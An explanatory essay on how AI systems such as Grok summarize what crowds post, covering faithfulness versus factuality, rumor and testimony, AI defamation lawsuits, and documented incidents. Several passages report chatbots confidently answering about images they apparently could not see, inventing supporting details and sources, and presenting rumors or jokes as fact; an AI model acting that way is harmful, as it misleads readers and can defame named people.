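# How AI systems should summarize what a crowd is saying

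## What a summary of a crowd contains

A crowd summary is a short, AI-written account of what many people are posting about an event or topic. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses Grok to write each summary as a headline and a paragraph. Grok is a large language model (a program that learns from a vast body of text how to produce more of it) from Elon Musk's company xAI. Readers use these summaries to find out what is going on without scrolling through thousands of posts.

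A summary of what people are saying can slip into stating what is happening, even within a single clause. Much of what people post about a breaking event is rumor, which they pass on before anyone has verified it. A summary that repeats a rumor without attributing it makes it look like news, whether it turns out to be true or false.

### How posts become a paragraph

A typical system detects that a topic is surging, retrieves posts about it, groups them, has a model write a headline and paragraph, publishes the result, and updates it as more posts arrive.

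X's help page *Trends Recommendations* describes the first step. Software cuts the text of posts into phrases, often the names of people, places and organizations, and pairs them with facts about the author, such as location and the age of the account. It discards posts from accounts that X does not consider credible, such as new ones with few followers. It then counts the remaining phrases over several lengths of time and uses a statistical formula to score how "trendy" each one is. X detects millions of trends a day, so it has to choose which ones to show each reader. It first ranks them by *t* + 1.5*s*, where *t* is the trend score and *s* measures how well the topic matches the reader's interests. Machine-learning models trained on what people click then reorder the list to maximize engagement.

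None of these steps tests whether the posts are true. A false report of a disaster and a true one can produce the same burst of phrases and get the same score. The filter for credible accounts presumably removes plenty of spam, but it would also remove a witness who had just opened an account to post a photograph.

Retrieval means fetching posts or documents and placing them in a model's input before it answers. A model's training ended before this morning's events, so the fetched text is its only evidence about them. X's engineers announced "Stories on X" on May 3, 2024, in a post reproduced in *Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature* (2024). Paying subscribers could find the feature in the app's Explore tab. Musk explained its unusual design in an email to the technology newsletter Big Technology, which reported his answers in *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News*. Grok would work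 solely from what people posted, sometimes tens of thousands of posts for a single summary, and would not look directly at the text of articles. The newsletter's reporter had written to Musk after Grok summarized a *Time* magazine story without linking to it, and Musk agreed that Grok needed to do better at displaying relevant posts, including the one that linked to the article.

Even a system that works only from posts can take in journalism, because users can paste long stretches of an article into their posts, as The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* pointed out. Grok then gets the reporting secondhand, in whatever portion the users chose and mixed with their commentary, and has no original to compare it with. How much this matters depends on the topic. Geek News Central's *X Launches Stories Delivering News Summarized by Grok AI* (2024) described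 a screenshot from the first days that showed stories about Apple's earnings and aid to Ukraine next to one headed "Musk Experts Debate National Debt". The debt story summarized a conversation that had taken place on X, so a careful reader could check every word of it against the posts, but could not check a company's earnings that way.

Apple has described in detail how it groups statements from user reviews for the paragraphs that now summarize them in its App Store. According to Heise's *App Store*, the system first filters out spam, insults and fraudulent reviews. A specially tuned language model then extracts the core statements from each review. Each statement covers one aspect of the app in standardized wording, with one topic and one sentiment, so that the system can compare it with statements from other reviews. Another model sorts the statements into topics, and the system selects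 the most relevant topics. The finished paragraph is 100 to 300 characters long, and Apple wants its balance of praise and complaint to reflect broad user opinion.

This suits reviews well, because most reviewers have presumably used the app, and forty complaints about crashes are good evidence that it crashes. Heise points out, though, that angry reviews about bugs fixed long ago can distort the picture. It suits breaking news less well, because most people who post about a disaster have not seen it, so forty posts may contain one first-hand observation or none.

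X's guide for software developers includes the complete record of one Grok story, from November 2025, about a fall in the share price of the cloud-computing company Nebius. The summary paragraph says that Nebius announced the quarter's revenue. This is attribution, wording that tells the reader whose claim it is. The paragraph then gives the reasons for the fall, a cooling AI sector and a net loss, as an unmarked assertion, a claim from the posts that the summary states as its own. It ends with "X users see the dip as a buying opportunity", without saying how many users or which ones. A one-line teaser in the same record attributes the optimism to "analysts and investors" and calls the opportunity "a golden buying chance", so within about a hundred words the same opinion is credited to two different groups and stated at two different strengths.

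X's help pages also describe an older way of explaining a trend, in which staff monitor the list of trends and add context by hand. They can attach a representative post, which at least shows its author's name, or write a headline and description.

The Nebius record contains the text, the numbers of ten posts, and a disclaimer that the story summarizes posts on X, that it "may evolve over time", and that Grok can make mistakes. X's post numbers encode when each post was made, and the story's number appears to follow the same scheme. By those numbers, the ten posts appeared within 25 minutes of one another on November 14, and the story followed about ten minutes after the last. Musk had promised in 2024 that summaries would change as more information became available. X last updated this record three days after the story appeared, but the record lists no post newer than the story. One sample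 can't establish how X usually handles updates, but it gives an idea of how quickly a story can follow the posts it summarizes.

The feature looks much the same in late 2026. X's technical specification, *Search News*, defines each item as "An AI generated news story" and provides fields for the headline, paragraph, teaser, category, keywords, the people and organizations involved, the posts, the disclaimer and the time of the last update. It has no field for the number of separate sources behind the story, whether anyone has verified it, or what an earlier version said. X's *Get news stories by ID* still listed the same fields in October 2026. The disclaimer fits Musk's rule that Grok should read only posts, though it does not exclude other inputs. Everything PR News, a trade site for publicists, reports that trends on X in 2026 often come with a Grok paragraph describing what is happening.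 Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, reported that marketers can also ask Grok bots conversational questions, and the bots can now search posts and brand mentions and describe trends in reply. The customer then picks the topic, which removes the detection step but leaves all the later ones.

### A thousand posts about a bridge

Suppose a loud noise near a bridge prompts 1,000 posts within an hour, and an AI system retrieves all of them.

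| Posts | What they contain |
|---|---|
| 700 | One post claiming that the bridge has collapsed, and 699 exact copies of it |
| 180 | Paraphrases of that post |
| 60 | Questions about whether it is true |
| 45 | Jokes |
| 10 | Posts from people nearby: eight heard a loud noise, two show the bridge standing |
| 5 | Posts from officials and reporters, who say that the bridge is closed for inspection |

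The claim that the bridge collapsed appears in 880 posts, all of which trace back to one. Whoever wrote that post may have seen something, misheard something or made it up, and the copies don't help determine which. The two pictures and the five reports of a closure bear most directly on the state of the bridge. If the system displayed ten random posts under its summary, about nine would repeat the collapse claim, and the chance of including any of those seven more direct posts would be about 7 percent.

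A model could write any of the following from this material:

- "The bridge has collapsed."
- "People say that the bridge has collapsed."
- "One post says so and 879 posts repeat it."

These statements are about different things, though a hurried reader may take much the same message from all of them. The first is about the bridge itself. The second is about what people believe, or at least what they are willing to assert. The third is about how the claim spread, and someone could establish it without knowing where the bridge is. Any one of them can be true while any other is false, as a few variations on the case show.

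| Situation | "The bridge has collapsed" | "People say that it has" | "One post says so, 879 repeat it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge stands, and 879 people repeat one mistaken post | False | True | True |
| The bridge fell at four in the morning and nobody has posted yet | True | False | False |
| The bridge fell, and 880 people on the riverbank each post what they saw | True | True | False |
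| The bridge stands, and one person runs all 880 accounts | False | False | True |

The last row is plausible. In a risk assessment required by European law, X (2025) lists coordinated activity to artificially amplify hashtags and trends among the kinds of manipulation it deals with. In that situation, the "people" saying that the bridge fell are one person with many accounts.

The first and third rows matter most for a summarizer because they are easy to confuse. In both, 880 posts report a collapse. If the system has reduced each post to a standardized statement and counted the statements, it may have discarded the information that distinguishes witnesses from people copying someone else's report. Recovering that information requires tracing posts back to their sources, which is a separate task.

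### Faithful to the posts, true of the world

Researchers who study summaries distinguish faithfulness from factuality, though people often call both "accuracy". A summary is faithful if it agrees with its sources, whether or not they are right, and factual if what it says is true.

The sentence "The bridge has collapsed" can meet one standard and fail the other. If a model reads only the 880 posts that report a collapse, but the bridge is still standing, the sentence is faithful but false. Suppose instead that the model reads only the five posts from officials and reporters, who say that the bridge is closed for inspection, and the bridge falls while the model is writing. The same sentence is then true only by luck, and it is unfaithful because nothing in the input supports it.

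Musk promised both faithfulness and factuality in his emails to Big Technology. He promised faithfulness when he wrote of Grok, "It's summarizing what people say on X." His stated goal of "maximally accurate and timely information" seems to promise factuality. A system restricted to posts can be factual only when the posts are right, or when the right ones are present and the model gives them enough weight. Looking back in February 2025, the magazine CJR credited Grok's summaries with capturing public sentiment effectively and faulted them for promoting false news stories. Both judgments can be correct, because a system that reflects a crowd well can repeat the crowd's errors.

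Attributing a claim to people changes what has to be true for the sentence to be accurate. "People say that the bridge has collapsed" is faithful to the thousand posts, and it is factual whether or not the bridge has collapsed, because people are saying so. But it omits the two pictures and the official closure, and a driver who reads it will probably still believe that the bridge has collapsed.

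## What the summarizer owes readers and the people it names

The driver might be no better off without a summary. Hardly anyone reads a thousand posts before leaving for work, and a driver who read a few dozen would probably miss both pictures of the bridge standing, while a model given all thousand always has them in its input. This is the strongest argument for summarizing a crowd at all, but it holds only if the summary mentions the pictures.

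Summaries may also improve the conversation. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written summaries in two preregistered online experiments where participants could interact on simulated social media. The summaries raised the quality of people's comments without a systematic rise in toxicity or negative emotion. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments came closer in meaning to the summaries, which the researchers call "informational anchors".

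People can write better comments without holding truer beliefs, and a simulated discussion of social problems is very different from a bridge emergency. For breaking news, the side effects are more worrying. Someone who engages less with a thread is less likely to find the picture that the summary left out, and if the anchor is wrong, people will presumably still argue in its terms. The form of the summary may matter too. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) used simulated threads and 144 participants to study two forms, a written account of the discussion and a percentage breakdown of who agreed and disagreed. A breakdown for the bridge would correctly report that 88 percent of posts say it has collapsed, but it would be a terrible summary.

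### Three answers, tried on the bridge

One view is that a crowd summary should report what people say and let readers judge whether it's true. Musk described Grok's job roughly this way. A model that has only posts to go on can't tell whether a bridge is standing, but it can report what the posts claim, and anyone can check its work. This approach also keeps the company that runs the platform from ruling on every dispute among its users. It seems right for an argument about the national debt.

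For the bridge, this view produces "People say that the bridge has collapsed." But people usually mention what others are saying in order to pass on the claim itself. Someone who tells a friend that "people say" diners got sick at a restaurant expects the friend to eat somewhere else, just as if they had said that diners got sick there. Reporting everything people say, as a defender might propose, would include the two posts with the pictures, but also 45 jokes. Picking out the two requires judging which posts bear on whether the bridge is standing, which this view was supposed to avoid.

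On a stricter view, the summarizer may state only what someone has verified. Here the summary would be "The bridge is closed for inspection", which is short, true and all that most drivers need. The argument is that readers take a news summary as fact, so the only safe summary is one they can rely on without thinking about it. This rule also best protects anyone the crowd is accusing.

Its weakness shows fifty minutes earlier, before any official has posted, when the summary has nothing to report and the rumor spreads anyway. Even after officials post, a driver who has already heard about a collapse can't tell whether "closed for inspection" contradicts the story or cautiously confirms it. And a system that has access only to posts can't inspect a bridge. It can only check whether an official account has posted something, so "verified" comes to mean "from a source of the kind we trust". Trusting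 such sources is usually sensible, but officials are sometimes wrong, and occasionally they spread the rumor themselves.

The remaining view is that a summary should report each claim with its source and how well the evidence so far supports it. The bridge paragraph would then read: "Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. Hundreds of posts say it has collapsed, but they trace back to a single post, and two pictures from nearby show it standing." This approach also gives drivers something they can act on early, when the paragraph might read: "One widely copied post says the bridge has collapsed. No official has confirmed it."

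The drawback is that the system has much more to get wrong. It has to trace the copies, recognize the officials and notice the pictures, and a mistake about a source can do more harm than leaving the source out. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that one of them included the claim that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". In the complaint, he says that the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. If he is right, the overview named a source for its claim, just as this view recommends, and the attribution made a false claim more believable.

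Reporting a rumor, even with a note on how well supported it is, spreads it to people who hadn't heard it, which is a reason to leave some claims out. For a rumor about a bridge, this seems a minor drawback, because a closed road is worth knowing about, most readers will hear the rumor anyway, and nobody's reputation depends on it.

### When passing on a claim vouches for it

Philosophers discuss this under the heading of testimony, which covers how people come to believe things on someone else's word. Many think that telling someone something gives the listener certain rights. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, describes two: the right to complain if the claim turns out false, and the right to "pass the epistemic buck" by sending anyone who challenges the claim back to the person who made it. Boyd asks whether listeners still have these rights online.

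Someone who asserts that the bridge has collapsed is responsible for whether that is true, while someone who reports that the fire chief said so is responsible only for the quotation and can refer further questions to the chief. "People say that the bridge has collapsed" looks like a report of the same kind, but it doesn't identify a source. The company behind the summary disowns the claim, and the 879 people who repeated it can each point to someone else, so a reader who wants to complain needs the first post.

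Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, quotes a definition of testimony from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey under which the audience, as well as the speaker, can determine which of the two is going on. On her account, an act of communication is testimony that something is so if the speaker reasonably intends to convey that, or if it "is reasonably taken as conveying" it. The second condition is useful for machines because we can ask what a reasonable reader would take a language model's paragraph to convey without settling the disputed question of whether the model intends anything.

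In a 2006 chapter that Dentith discusses at length, C. A. J. Coady argued that rumor is a pathology of testimony, the ordinary process gone wrong. His two main reasons were that a rumor can start from "the merest speculation" and that the person passing it on often has no competence in the matter and may know it. If testimony requires even a little authority, a lot of rumor doesn't qualify. Coady also worried that people embellish rumors as they pass them along. On this view, the 879 repetitions of the bridge post are close to worthless as evidence, because the people who made them were in no position to know.

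Dentith thinks this misdescribes what people are doing. In one example, an office worker, Ewan, tells his colleague Amanda something he has heard about their boss. He doesn't claim to know it, but he finds it plausible and wants to see whether it fits with what Amanda knows. If she says it can't be right, he should drop it; if she remembers something that supports it, the rumor becomes more credible. Dentith calls this "rumouring" and considers it a generally reliable kind of fact-checking, because implausible claims tend to die out as more people examine them. "Rumour-mongering" is the malicious or careless version, in which people spread a claim without caring whether it is true. David Coady went further in an earlier paper, *Rumour Has It* (2006), concluding that the usual arguments against believing rumors are extremely weak. In a passage Dentith quotes, Coady held that the mere fact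 that people are spreading a claim is some evidence for it.

One of Dentith's examples is a 2011 Twitter rumor that President Obama was about to announce the death of Osama bin Laden. The rumor was accurate, and it began spreading almost an hour before the White House press conference. A summary limited to what someone had verified would have left it out during that hour.

The bridge rumor shows how this process can fail, though. The 60 people asking whether the story is true are doing what Ewan did, but the 699 exact copies are weaker evidence of checking, since a person can repost something in a second without verifying it. People who doubt a rumor mostly scroll past it instead of saying, like Amanda, "that can't be right," so a count of posts includes the people the rumor convinced but almost none of those it didn't. Dentith's test also checks only whether a claim fits what people already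 believe, and a collapse fits very well after a loud noise near a bridge.

Axel Gelfert argues that the value of a rumor depends on what other information is available. He draws on the idea of "coverage-reliability", which applies where a person can reason, "If that weren't true, I would have heard by now." In a city with working news desks and a transport department that answers the phone, an hour of official silence after a rumor that a bridge has collapsed is good evidence that it is still standing. Where officials hide disasters, the same silence is weak evidence, and a rumor may carry information that people can't get any other way. A summarizer that serves both places therefore shouldn't discount rumors equally in each. It can tell readers what officials have and haven't said, and let them apply what they know about their own officials.

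All of these accounts assume people who can answer back. A summary takes the rumor out of that exchange and delivers it to readers, most of whom can't reply to whoever started it. Dentith describes a comparable case from North Maluku, Indonesia, where leaflets containing rumors about Christian or Muslim enemies circulated in 1999 and 2000. The claims were already hearsay, but they gained authority from being in writing and helped set off communal violence. Dentith argues that news media do something similar when they report a rumor as fact because it is newsworthy, without assessing whether it is plausible.

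Placing a summary in a news tab can have the same effect, by Lackey's definition, if the placement changes what a reasonable reader takes the words to convey. Readers who see "Bridge collapses" between a company's earnings and an election result will take it as a report of a collapse, even if a disclaimer elsewhere on the page mentions errors. I would not extend this to claims that the headline clearly attributes to someone, because no newspaper reader takes "Mayor accuses rival of theft" to mean that the rival is guilty. In that case, the placement conveys only that the accusation deserves attention.

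### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic addresses this distinction in the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. A model can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, provided the context makes clear that it is doing so. It can likewise report a crowd's claims, as long as readers can tell that it is reporting. Anthropic also wants its models to express exactly as much confidence as they have, and it counts a technically true statement or a selective emphasis as deceptive if the aim is to create a false impression. Writing "People say that the bridge has collapsed" comes close to deception when the model's input includes the pictures of the standing bridge.

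In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec, which does not govern Grok, has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation and honesty and transparency as one of its five values. The people whose intent matters may want different things from a crowd summary. The platform may want a lively paragraph, while the reader wants to know whether to take another road.

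### When the claim is about a person

Suppose the first post had said that a named engineer took bribes and let the bridge decay, and 879 people had repeated it. "People say that the engineer took bribes" would be as faithful to the posts as the sentence about the collapse was. But that summary may end the engineer's career, while the false rumor about the bridge delays the driver by twenty minutes.

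Under the common law's long-standing republication rule, someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally liable as if they had made it first, even if they name their source. Without the rule, people could avoid liability for spreading a defamatory claim by adding "people say" to it.

In the United States, Section 230 protects websites and their users from liability for much of what other people post. Its protection is less clear when someone adds their own words. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to “Editorializing” About Third-Party Content*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses Marvin v. Lanctot, a Minnesota case in which one defendant appears to have shared another's post in a Facebook group with the introduction "What a brave parent group to come forward". The court had to consider whether Section 230 displaces the republication rule online. As the post's title indicates, the protection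 doesn't cover a person's own editorializing. A crowd summary, unlike a list of posts, consists of new sentences, so a company that relied on Section 230 would have to explain why those sentences count as other people's content.

Journalists have a narrower defense called neutral reportage, which comes from Edwards v. National Audubon Society, a 1977 federal appeals court decision. The *New York Times* had reported that the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, was accusing scientists who defended the pesticide DDT of being paid to lie. The newspaper named scientists and printed their denials. Some of them sued and won a jury verdict, but the appeals court reversed it. The court held that when a responsible, prominent organization makes serious charges against a public figure, the press may report them accurately and neutrally, even if the reporter doubts them, because the fact that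 the charges were made is itself news.

Other courts have rejected the privilege, including Pennsylvania's highest court in 2004, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. Even where courts recognize it, it would do little to protect the summary about the engineer. An anonymous account is not a responsible, prominent organization, the engineer is probably not a public figure, and 879 copies don't change either fact. The reasoning in Edwards fits much better with a summary reporting, for example, that a senator has accused a minister of corruption and that the minister denies it.

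No court in the current AI suits has had to decide how these doctrines apply to a summary of posts. The suits concern chatbots and search summaries, and the plaintiffs mostly allege that the AI made the claims up. But the suits show how judges are treating two arguments that a company running a crowd summarizer would want to make: that readers know not to trust AI, and that nobody at the company knew the claim was false.

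In Keene's case, Google argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that the suit could go forward. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14.

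Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has gotten about as far in court. He first sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely said he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he later dropped that case, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes it as settled. In his suit against Google, he lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, many of which accuse him of crimes, and alleges that the AI also made up its sources. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. On July 24, 2026, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss any part of the suit.

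The ruling is a limited victory. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, and Google had assumed for the sake of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that point. Adams also declined to weigh the disclaimers, because the record didn't establish which users had seen them. She contrasted the case with Walters v. OpenAI, in which a Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence. That evidence confirmed that the user had seen disclaimers, and the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

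A court in Munich gave disclaimers far less weight. UTS (2026) reports that people who searched for two Munich publishers together with the word "scam" got an AI Overview that wrongly linked the companies to scams. The court issued a preliminary injunction against Google. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, it found that the Overview had combined material from several sources into a structure that none of them had, and had presented an answer of its own. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument and called the Overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content". *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. If the reasoning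 is upheld, it would seem to apply at least as well to a paragraph that combines a thousand posts as to one that combines a few web pages.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, gives the most concrete account of harm. Its salespeople noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the company put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court, according to Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation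 Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). So far, the dispute has been about which court should hear the case.

Once someone complains about a false statement, it is harder for a company to argue that nobody knew it was false. Public figures suing for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck alleges that he sent Google two notices before any of the 22 statements appeared. Keene alleges that he first complained in May 2025 and that false Overviews were still appearing in September 2026. The Munich court record includes a search that returned much the same accusations after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

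Part of the difficulty may be technical, since a chatbot or search summary can generate new text for each query, and correcting one answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be right. A crowd summary on X is easier to fix because it is a single stored text, so every reader of that story can get the corrected version. An engineer who finds a false accusation in one can reasonably expect the company to take it down the same day. It would be even better to hold accusations against named people to the stricter rule from the start, and publish them only once someone other than the crowd has established them, or when the accusation is itself a public event with an identifiable accuser.

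## Where deployed summaries have gone wrong, and how often

Software was misreporting what crowds were talking about years before the chatbots and search summaries at issue in the lawsuits appeared. Sorting the mistakes by the step that failed is useful because a system that promotes a false story needs a different fix from one that misreads a joke.

### Popularity taken for news

Until August 2016, a small team of editors chose and described the topics in Facebook's Trending list. Facebook dismissed them that month, after accusations that they were suppressing conservative news, and had software pick the topics and engineers approve them. Within three days, the list was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The story came from a partisan website, and many people were sharing it. Facebook took it down after several hours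 and apologized, explaining that the topic had qualified because enough articles and posts mentioned it, which is what a trend detector measures. Facebook closed the list in 2018.

On October 2, 2017, the morning after a gunman killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas, users of the anonymous message board 4chan misidentified the gunman as a man who had nothing to do with the attack. Google's Top Stories box then showed their thread to people who searched for the man's name. Hardly anyone had written about him before, so the busy thread had little competition in search results. Google said that the thread appeared briefly for a small number of searches and that its software replaced it within hours. Even without summarizing the thread, the box harmed the man by putting strangers' guesses about him under a heading that readers associate with reporters.

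Twitter put together a team in 2020 to explain trending topics and brought in AP and Reuters a year later, according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). Musk laid off the team after he bought the company in 2022. On April 4, 2024, X began rolling out a redesigned Explore page with headlines and summaries written by Grok. One of the headlines that day was false: "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles".

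Iran had not struck Tel Aviv. Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week, so people expected retaliation. Iran did fire drones and missiles at Israel nine days after the rumor. The rumor would have passed Dentith's test, because it fit what people already knew.

Mashable thought the topic took off because a burst of paying accounts posted the same copied text about an Iranian attack, which would mean the system counted copies of one claim as separate reports. X displayed many of those posts under the summary, along with an unverified video of explosions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) suggested instead that Grok had worked from users' speculation about a possible attack, which would mean it presented speculation as fact. Both inferred the cause from what X showed the public, but Mashable's account is more convincing because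 it describes the posts in detail.

The headline ran in the sidebar of X's main page, where the trending topics used to be. A small note under the summary said that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should verify what it wrote. Screenshots show the headline was up on April 4, but not how long it stayed up. The next day, X made the Grok chatbot available to all Premium subscribers.

### Jokes read literally

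When a solar eclipse crossed North America on April 8, 2024, people on X pretended not to know what was going on. The comedian Michael Ian Black demanded in capital letters to know what was happening to the sun, and another user claimed not to "want to alarm anyone". According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse*, Grok's headline was "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". The summary described widespread public concern and said scientific authorities had offered no official statement or explanation.

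Astronomers had explained the eclipse long before it happened. But everyone who was joking already knew the explanation, so the posts probably didn't include it. If so, the part about scientific authorities rested on the assumption that no explanation existed because the posts didn't mention one. A summarizer that reads only posts should never make that inference without stating its source. "None of these posts mentions an official explanation" would have been accurate. It might also have alerted an editor, but X no longer had one.

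Days earlier, an earthquake had shaken New York. Users joked that the mayor would send thousands of police officers into subway stations to shoot the earthquake before it happened again. The Decoder reports that Grok also treated this joke as fact.

The best-known case came later that month, when the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game. X users posted that he was throwing bricks, which is basketball slang for bad misses. Grok wrote a story about Thompson damaging homes in Sacramento with actual bricks, and it reached number five on the trending list. The story described broken windows, a shocked community and an investigation by the authorities, with no injuries and no comment yet from Thompson. None of these details could have come from the game. They are typical of local crime reports, and Grok seems to have added them after misinterpreting the posts as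 news of a crime.

Attribution would have helped with the missile headline. "Many accounts are posting that Iran has struck Tel Aviv, and no government has confirmed it" would have been faithful to the posts and useful to readers. But attribution would not have fixed the brick story, because "People say that Klay Thompson vandalized homes" is false both about Thompson and about what people meant. A system has to work out what a post means before it can attribute a claim to the person who wrote it.

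Systems that read professional journalism make this mistake too. In June 2025, Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, as part of a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The study's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), reproduces Gemini's answer, which relied on a Radio France comedy segment and quoted its punchlines as evidence. Gemini's link for the segment led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The segment had a named author and a reputable publisher, but a reader can't tell from those details that it was a joke.

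### A forged source repeated

In December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun away from one of them. A website registered that day and made to look like a news outlet credited the rescue to an invented man, "Edward Crabtree". The name spread on X, and Grok repeated it in replies to users. Grok later corrected itself and attributed the mistake to viral posts, suggesting that the name might have come from a reporting error or a joke.

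Grok picked up the false claim from a crowd of posts that were repeating a single article. Tracing the posts back to that article would have been right, but the article would have looked like a news report. The best clue was the website's age. X's trend system already treats new accounts with few followers as less trustworthy, and it would make sense to treat websites that appear on the day of an attack the same way.

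Meta's chatbot repeated a similar forgery in July 2026, during a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and described what the report supposedly said. *Le Point* had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find any official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse much if a reader has to scroll past seven repetitions of the falsehood to find one.

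In another 2026 case, AI systems responded differently to the same false claim. Chinese state media reported that a huge number of Taiwanese people had signed a petition against their president, Lai Ching-te. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, it replied that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited the petition.

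### Compression that changed the claim

In late 2024, iPhones began shortening stacks of notifications into a line or two. Apple's mistakes came from summarizing news alerts, not crowds. On November 21, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Apple's software reduced the *New York Times* alert to "Netanyahu arrested". In December, a summary of BBC alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was in custody over the killing of a health-insurance executive, had shot himself. In January, another summary described the darts player Luke Littler as world champion several hours before he won the final.

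The BBC complained in mid-December. Apple promised on January 6 to label the summaries more clearly, and ten days later it began suspending them for news and entertainment apps. Each summary disappeared once a reader cleared it, but the feature kept producing new ones for about five weeks after the complaint. Apple brought the feature back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that summarizing can change a headline's meaning.

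These alerts came from careful publishers and were correct, so checking the sources would have found nothing wrong. The software introduced the errors when it cut "warrant for" or turned a place in the final into a title. Readers also saw the result next to the publisher's logo, so the BBC appeared to vouch for something it had never reported. A crowd summary has more opportunity for this kind of mistake because it reduces thousands of posts to a paragraph and then to a headline.

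### Asking models about known falsehoods

Incidents show how a system can fail. To find out how often systems fail, several organizations have asked chatbots sets of questions and graded the answers.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, tests models on the claims it is about to debunk. Since February 2026, its reporters have written a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about each claim. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini just before publishing their article and again afterward. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

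Many of the claims attached a false picture or caption to a real event. Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning ambulances for a real image of an arson attack on a Jewish charity in London. It also identified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT made the same mistake about the Glasgow fire and gave the footage a false history that included an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. These details make the error worse, because a reader would take them as a sign that somebody had checked.

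The 39 are entries in a list: 33 cover questions from before publication, and six cover mistakes that Full Fact found afterward. One entry can include up to four models, so the first 33 represent about 60 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of them. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the share of answers that were wrong is unknown.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer channel, which differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The use of links matters a lot because 27 of the 33 entries are about pictures or videos. A model that couldn't open the link would have been guessing about an image it had never seen. But in that case it should have answered that it couldn't see the image, and the models gave confident answers instead.

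Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But by then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles online. In Full Fact's own second round, every model that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight corrected its answer. Other answers did not improve, and Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but added that Mamdani was not the mayor. A crowd summary usually appears in the first hour, before any fact-check exists, so the relevant answers here are those given before Full Fact published its articles.

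NewsGuard has the longest series of results. In each audit for its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard tests every chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading online, using three prompts per claim, for a total of 30 answers per chatbot. One prompt is a neutral question, another assumes that the claim is true, and the third is written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Analysts grade each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, and an answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as misinformation.

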